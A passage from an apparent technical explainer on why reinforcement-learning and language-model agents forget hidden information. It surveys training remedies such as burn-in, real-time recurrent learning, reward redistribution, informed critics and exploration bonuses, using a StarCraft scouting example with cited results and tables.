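Once the segment is gone, the agent is in the same state in both games, so it will treat them the same until it observes a difference, which may be the arrival of the aircraft. Reading the summary better can't help, because the summary no longer distinguishes the two games. An agent can find a forgotten key by searching the room again. Here it could send another scout, but it has lost its reason to do so.

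In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a language model summarized a conversation of about 25 turns without knowing what anyone would ask later. The conversation included eye-catching names and places, along with a dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, that determined an amount of money. As the space for notes shrank, the share of cases in which a second model could work out the right amount fell from 46% to zero. The notes kept the names and an outdated conclusion but left out the rule. Telling the first model to prioritize source facts over conclusions kept the share between 56% and 82%.

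The bad notes were worse than empty ones, because they led the second model to repeat the wrong amount in up to 39% of trials, while with empty notes it always declined to answer. In StarCraft, a note that the enemy relies on ground troops could mislead an agent in a similar way if the sighting that contradicts it is no longer in memory. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that a summary can preserve a conclusion while removing the evidence needed to revise it. Keeping the latest steps in full doesn't solve this, because an old observation can suddenly become more useful than a recent one.

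Repeatedly rewriting a summary adds further errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that condensed their experience into written lessons and kept revising them. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems it had drawn its lessons from. Its performance rose by 6.8 points when it could not rewrite old lessons, and by 26.8 when it also could not see them while writing new ones. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary affects the next.

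The alternative is to shorten what the agent normally reads but keep the original. *EdgeMem* (2026) traced 27 failures of agents with written memories. In some, the memory still held the evidence but the search missed it, which a better search could fix. Only information lost when the memory was written could not be recovered.

*Folio* (2026) replaces old parts of an agent's history with short entries that the agent can open to see the full text. This cut the typical amount of text in view from 242,000 tokens to 64,000, and agents opened the entries often. An agent surprised by the first aircraft could use such entries to look up the scout's report, but it would need a reason to look earlier if it were to prepare before the aircraft arrived.

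## Which changes to training help?

Agents often forget even when their networks have room for the information, so engineers try to fix the training. Some remedies train the network on more realistic memories. Others carry the error signal further back in time, bring distant rewards closer, or increase the benefit of remembering.

### Starting from realistic states

Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that training draws on repeatedly. When training replays a sequence from the middle of a game, the recurrent network needs a state to start from. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros, which is also its state at the start of a game.

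Suppose a scout sees the enemy building in the fifth minute, and training replays 80 steps from the ninth minute, when the aircraft arrive. If the network's recurrent state starts at zero, it has no record of the sighting, so these steps can only teach it to act without that information. It also trains only on states that build up within 80 steps, about 11 seconds at 7.5 observations a second, while in a real game it has to act on states that have developed over thousands of steps.

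*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) compared ways to avoid this problem and introduced R2D2, an agent that uses the best of them. The first is to save the recurrent state along with the observations and start the replay from there. The saved state can contain the sighting, but it is stale because older weights produced it, and the current network may interpret its numbers differently. The second is burn-in, which runs the network through the opening part of the sequence, for example 40 steps, to bring the state up to date with the current weights. The network then learns only from the rest of the sequence.

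Burn-in from a zero state could not restore the sighting, because 40 steps cover only about five seconds, so the saved state has to preserve it. Kapturowski and colleagues found that starting from zeros distorted the agent's value estimates the most, and that combining saved states with burn-in helped consistently. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games, but it also gathered experience on many machines at once, so that result does not measure the effect of burn-in alone.

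A more exact solution is to rebuild the state from the beginning after each change to the weights, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes for language models. For a game agent, this could mean processing thousands of steps to train on the last 80. Engineers can also use fresher data. In early tests for OpenAI Five, training on data from about eight versions earlier slowed learning significantly. Berner and colleagues therefore had their machines send data after every 34 seconds of play instead of waiting for the end of a game.

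### Preparing for longer games

Even with fresh states, a network can fail when a game lasts longer than its training sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied this problem in recurrent language models in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They proposed that a network trained on short texts, with its state starting at zero each time, learns to handle only the states that short texts produce. In one model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the numbers in the state almost doubled by token 8,192.

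To test this, they trained three existing models for another 100 steps with four kinds of starting state:

- random noise with a fixed spread
- noise with the same average and spread as the states at the end of training texts
- the final state from an unrelated text
- the final state from the previous part of the same text

Fixed noise helped only the smallest model, and only slightly, while fitted noise helped the two smallest. Using either kind of real final state worked for all three models on texts of 32,000 tokens. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models could handle 128,000 tokens.

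The network's final state after reading an unrelated text contains nothing useful about the new one, so starting training from that state mainly teaches the network to work with a memory that is already full. Before this training, the first words of a long text had far too much influence on later predictions, much as a single corrupted screen disturbed the CartPole agents long after it had passed. The training reduced the influence of those first words.

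A model can learn to ignore old words without remembering the important ones, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested recall. One model, fine-tuned with fitted noise on texts of 2,048 tokens, could find a five-digit number anywhere in a text of 256,000 tokens. A small model that had learned to copy strings of up to 100 tokens copied strings of 300 with 47% accuracy when training started from real final states and 27% when it started from zeros. The same method would be easy to try on a game agent by starting its training sequences from states reached late in other games.

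### Carrying the error signal further

With truncated training, a network cannot learn to store an observation from before the training window. The obvious remedy is a longer window, but longer windows take more memory to train. OpenAI Five would have needed a window of about 1,800 steps, instead of 16, to include a sighting from four minutes earlier. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tried windows of 2 to 32 steps and generally found small gains from longer ones. It also warns that longer windows take more time to train and can make training less stable.

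Real-time recurrent learning removes the window. Instead of storing the past and working backward, the computer carries forward a record S_t of how each weight has affected the current state:

S_t = J_t + B_t · S_(t−1)

J_t is the direct effect of the weights at this step, and B_t is the effect of the previous state on the current one. When an error arrives, the computer combines it with S_t to get a gradient that covers the whole game so far, without needing any earlier observations.

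A plain recurrent network with 512 units has 512² recurrent weights, each of which can affect all 512 units, so the record S_t contains about 134 million numbers. Updating it takes roughly 512⁴, or 69 billion, multiplications at every step. Researchers have therefore developed versions with lower computing requirements. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (Shalev-Merin, 2026) lists how the requirements of several of them grow with the number of units, n. The last column applies these formulas to 512 units and ignores constant factors.

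| Version | What it changes | Cost per step | With 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | n⁴ | 69 billion |
| Sparse | Follows only four paths into each unit | 4n³ | 537 million |
| Kronecker sum | Stores the record in a compact approximate form | n³ | 134 million |
| Rank one | Compresses the record into one noisy summary | n² | 262,000 |
| Self-connected units | Removes connections between units | n² | 262,000 |

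The last version keeps the calculation exact by allowing each unit to connect only to itself. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* explains that almost any linear recurrent network with connections between its units has an equivalent with this restriction, provided that the stored numbers can be complex.

Farr and colleagues used such a network to test learning from one observation at a time. Agents trained with one-step gradients failed to recall a cue after more than 16 steps, while those trained with the exact record stayed near the maximum reward up to 48 steps (about six seconds at 7.5 observations a second) and got worse at 64. Real-time recurrent learning removes truncation but not the vanishing gradient, because each step multiplies the old record by B_t.

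Farr and colleagues also kept the exact record only for the recurrent layer. The layers that interpret each observation learned only from their immediate effect on the state. In StarCraft, those layers would have to recognize the enemy building, but they would not learn from a later loss how their output had affected the memory. The record becomes stale because the weights change at every step, and the resulting error grew as the delay increased from 4 to 16 steps. A mathematical correction reduced this error, and learning at 16 steps seemed faster and steadier with it.

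Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023) tested the exact method on larger problems in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, also using self-connected units. On memory tasks in first-person 3D worlds, their agent matched or outperformed R2D2 with less than an eighth as much experience. They point out that the method becomes computationally demanding again when a network has several recurrent layers, because the record must also track how each layer affects the ones above it.

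Shalev-Merin's sparse version seems to offer ordinary networks an alternative that takes little computation, but it needs frequent feedback. When the task was to predict the next value of a wave whose frequency suddenly changed, a 64-unit network had an error of 0.23 after the change if training followed no paths between units, 0.0015 if it followed four into each unit, and 0.0006 if it followed all 64. Ordinary one-step backpropagation also had an error of 0.0015, so this task did not require long-range credit. On tasks where feedback was rare, numerical errors built up and every version got worse, including the exact one. A game in which the only clear feedback on a forgotten building arrives minutes later is much closer to those tasks.

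*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) applies the approach to driving. The policy first learns by imitation and then continues learning as it drives, using either real-time recurrent learning or an approximation that needs less computation.

### Storing without learning what to store

A network does not need a long error signal if it never has to learn how to write to memory. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, fixed the writing rule and trained mainly the reading. Their memory is a matrix H_t, which changes by

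H_t = Λ_t · H_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

Here v_t holds the current and previous observations, and k_t is the key under which the network stores them. The key combines the two observations with the readings of a fixed clock, so the network can search by content or by time. Fixed random weights produce both k_t and v_t. Training adjusts Λ_t, which sets how quickly each row of the matrix fades, and the queries used to read the matrix.

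The agent reads from memory at the moment it decides, so even a one-step gradient specifies exactly how to improve its query. Elsayed and colleagues report almost perfect success in a T-maze where the agent had to look up an association and was rewarded only later. This agrees with Wang, He and Jin's finding that agents with frozen random memories often do as well as agents with trained ones.

The network would store a glimpsed enemy building without having to identify it as important. It would also store everything else, so in a long game other stored information could interfere with the record of the building, as in SHM's matrix.

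### Making distant rewards count

A later loss can train an agent only if the training objective gives it enough weight. Berner and colleagues describe this with the discount horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step in seconds and γ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives d seconds later keeps a fraction of about e^(−d/H) of its value. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a loss four minutes away counts for 26% of its full size. With a horizon of 720 seconds, it counts for 72%.

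Berner and colleagues took a skilled version of OpenAI Five that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting version, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank at the long end. AlphaStar's training did not discount the result of the game at all.

Lengthening the horizon leaves the truncation window unchanged. The discount factor determines how much a distant loss lowers the value estimate at the end of a window, while the window's length determines how many earlier steps the resulting error can correct. OpenAI Five's window stayed at 16 steps. A longer horizon therefore makes a surviving record of the enemy building more useful for predicting the result, but it cannot restore a record that is already lost.

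Berner and colleagues concluded that their training could assign credit over 6 to 12 minutes. This is plausible for actions such as gathering resources, whose effects remain visible. Their experiment did not test whether the agent remembered hidden facts for longer.

Reward redistribution moves the reward itself to an earlier step. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to predict a game's total reward from everything that had happened so far. If g_t is its prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

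r'_t = g_t − g_(t−1)

One training method rewards the agent for changes in its predicted chance of winning. If that chance rises from 50% to 70% when the agent builds anti-aircraft defenses, the agent receives a reward of 0.2 immediately instead of waiting for the result. Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the final prediction minus the initial one, so if the final prediction is correct, their total differs from the original reward only by a constant. The method made learning much faster on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also raised scores in Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

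The predictor can reward the defenses correctly only if its memory retains the sighting. It gets a clearer training signal than the policy because it learns to predict a known result, but it can lose the sighting too. The policy still has to keep the sighting in its own memory until it builds the defenses.

Temporal Value Transport can also reward the agent for gathering information that it uses much later. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with an external memory that it searches with attention. Whenever the agent relied strongly on a stored moment, the method added part of the agent's current value estimate to the reward for that earlier moment. If recalling the scout's report later helped the agent, training would reward the decision to send the scout.

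In one test of value transport, the agent could look for a colored square, then collected apples for 30 seconds, and then had to choose the matching color. Agents trained with value transport learned to look for the color first, while agents with the same kind of memory but no value transport mostly failed to learn this. The method depends on knowing which stored moment the agent used, so it does not transfer directly to an LSTM, which mixes all its past into one state.

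### A critic that sees through the fog

An informed critic can give the policy a stronger reason to remember. AlphaStar's value network was one, because it also received the opponent's observations during training. Suppose the enemy has a hidden aircraft factory in 20% of games, and the agent wins with these probabilities:

| | Agent builds anti-aircraft defenses | Agent builds none |
|---|---|---|
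| Enemy has the factory | 60% | 20% |
| Enemy has no factory | 50% | 60% |

If a training window ends before the attack, training uses the critic's estimate in place of the actual result. A critic without information about the factory averages over games with and without it. It estimates a 52% chance of winning whether or not the agent has defenses, so training doesn't favor either choice.

If the factory exists, a critic that sees hidden information estimates a 60% chance of winning with defenses and 20% without them. If the factory does not exist, the estimates are 50% with defenses and 60% without. The policy can benefit from this difference only if it builds defenses in the right games, so its recurrent state has to contain something that distinguishes the two cases, such as the sighting. Training can therefore reward the policy for using the sighting, minutes before the aircraft arrive.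 The agent does not use the critic during play, so the hidden information never reaches the policy.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the informed critic by training agents against a fixed mix of ten opponents on one map. The average win rate was 22% when the critic lacked the opponent's information and 82% when it had it. They said they used the method to make the value estimates less noisy, which helps an agent learn almost any skill. They did not measure what the LSTM remembered, so the gain cannot be attributed to better memory. Berner and colleagues did not use the method for Dota 2 but called it a promising direction.

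### Predicting hidden units

Engineers can also give the network a separate reason to remember. In a simulated game, the computer knows where every hidden unit is. During training, the network can try to estimate these units from its recurrent state and learn from its errors:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + c · prediction error

The constant c sets how much the predictions count in training. Forgetting a building produces a prediction error at every step, even if it rarely makes the agent lose. The network also has to update its memory when units move or die, because an outdated record makes its predictions worse. But if c is too large, the network may use its capacity on hidden details that do not affect its decisions.

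Gehring and colleagues' StarCraft LSTM had a side branch trained to predict the enemy's unit counts. The clearest evidence that such training objectives improve memory comes from simpler tasks, in which Lampinen and colleagues' agents and the Transformer in Mortar Mayhem relied on reconstructing what they had already seen. But reconstruction does not require a network to infer what has changed out of sight.

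### Opponents that exploit lapses

A more direct way to make remembering pay is to train against opponents that punish forgetting. AlphaStar's training included agents called main exploiters, which played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the training league could beat. The main agents then trained against saved copies of both. In half of its games, a main agent faced earlier players chosen with a weight of

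(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's win rate against that player and p sets how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one that it beats 90% of the time. An exploiter with a rare but effective trick therefore keeps returning until the agent can handle it.

Reserving some training games for past exploiters and players the agent can no longer beat can greatly increase the value of a memory. In the earlier example, the agent missed a win in 0.2% of training games because it forgot a threat. Suppose instead that 15% of games are reserved for these opponents, and that each of them hides a building and wins if the agent forgets it. Remembering the building would then raise the agent's win rate by 15 percentage points, and someone comparing two versions of the agent could detect the benefit in about 200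 games each instead of a million.

The exploiters raised the main agents' Elo ratings and also made the league as a whole harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues measured how well the best mixture of strategies from each league did against the others. This score was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. As training went on, the main agents also beat more of the 17 strategies held out from training, which included early flying units.

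These results show greater resistance to unfamiliar strategies, but the exploiters were not instructed to target memory. An agent could also stop an exploiter by taking routine precautions, even if its memory had not improved.

### Rewarding the agent for exploring

An agent cannot learn to remember a threat it never sees. Exploration bonuses address this by paying the agent a small reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested two such bonuses on agents with five kinds of memory and on agents with none. One of the bonuses, E3B, is

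b_t = φ_tᵀ C_(t−1)⁻¹ φ_t

The vector φ_t describes the current observation, and C summarizes the observations so far in the same game. In a grid where each square has its own entry in φ, the bonus is roughly 1 divided by the number of earlier visits to the current square.

The experiments used three tasks: a version of Mystery Path, where the path is invisible; MemoryS13, a version of MiniGrid-Memory where the agent has to look for the object it must later match; and TinyReproduce, where the agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and has to repeat them backward. The table gives success rates without and with E3B. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent designs.

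| Memory | Mystery Path | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
| None | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

In MemoryS13, the LSTM could evidently hold the cue, since it succeeded in 98% of trials once the bonus had trained it to look at the cue. Without the bonus it succeeded in 50%, which could easily be mistaken for forgetting. In TinyReproduce, the agent sees every symbol whatever it does, so exploring cannot help. In Mystery Path, the bonus mainly helped the newer networks, but the low scores of the LSTM and GRU do not prove that those two cannot learn the task. Pleines and colleagues had trained a GRU to master another version of it, and Malegaonkar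 and colleagues used the same training settings for every network.

Adding a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path in Mystery Path reduced every network's success rate to zero, even though the best possible strategy stayed the same. The agents had learned to stay on squares they knew were safe. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet started exploring again. A StarCraft agent that loses reward whenever a scout dies could likewise learn to stop scouting.

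Frequent rewards helped only when they encouraged the agent to find and use the information it needed. Rewarding agents for progress along the path raised RetNet's success rate to 75% without an exploration bonus, and adding one, E3B, lowered it to 61%. Rewarding them just as often for revisiting familiar squares left the success rate of every network with a memory at 7% or less.

### Which remedies were tested on hidden threats?

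The tests of these remedies differ in how closely they resemble tracking a hidden enemy:

| Remedy | Main tests | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Saved states and burn-in | Atari games and 3D worlds | Scores and errors in value estimates |
| Varied starting states | Long texts | Prediction and recall |
| Real-time recurrent learning | Delayed cues, small games, 3D worlds and simulated robots | Reward |
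| Fixed writing | Associative T-maze and text | Success and prediction |
| Longer discount horizon | Full games of Dota 2 | Win rate |
| Reward redistribution | Artificial tasks and Atari games | Learning speed and scores |
| Temporal Value Transport | 3D tasks with delays | Reward |
| Informed critic | StarCraft II on one map | Win rate |
| Training to reconstruct observations | Command sequences and 3D memory tasks | Success |
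| Exploiting opponents | StarCraft II on one map | Ratings and resistance to exploitation |
| Exploration bonuses | Small grid and symbol tasks | Success |

None of these tests followed a hidden enemy from the first sighting to the agent's response. The three remedies tested in full strategy games improved results against opponents who could hide their units, but an agent can also win more often by fighting better, managing its economy better or taking routine precautions. The delayed-cue tasks test memory more directly, but in much simpler settings.
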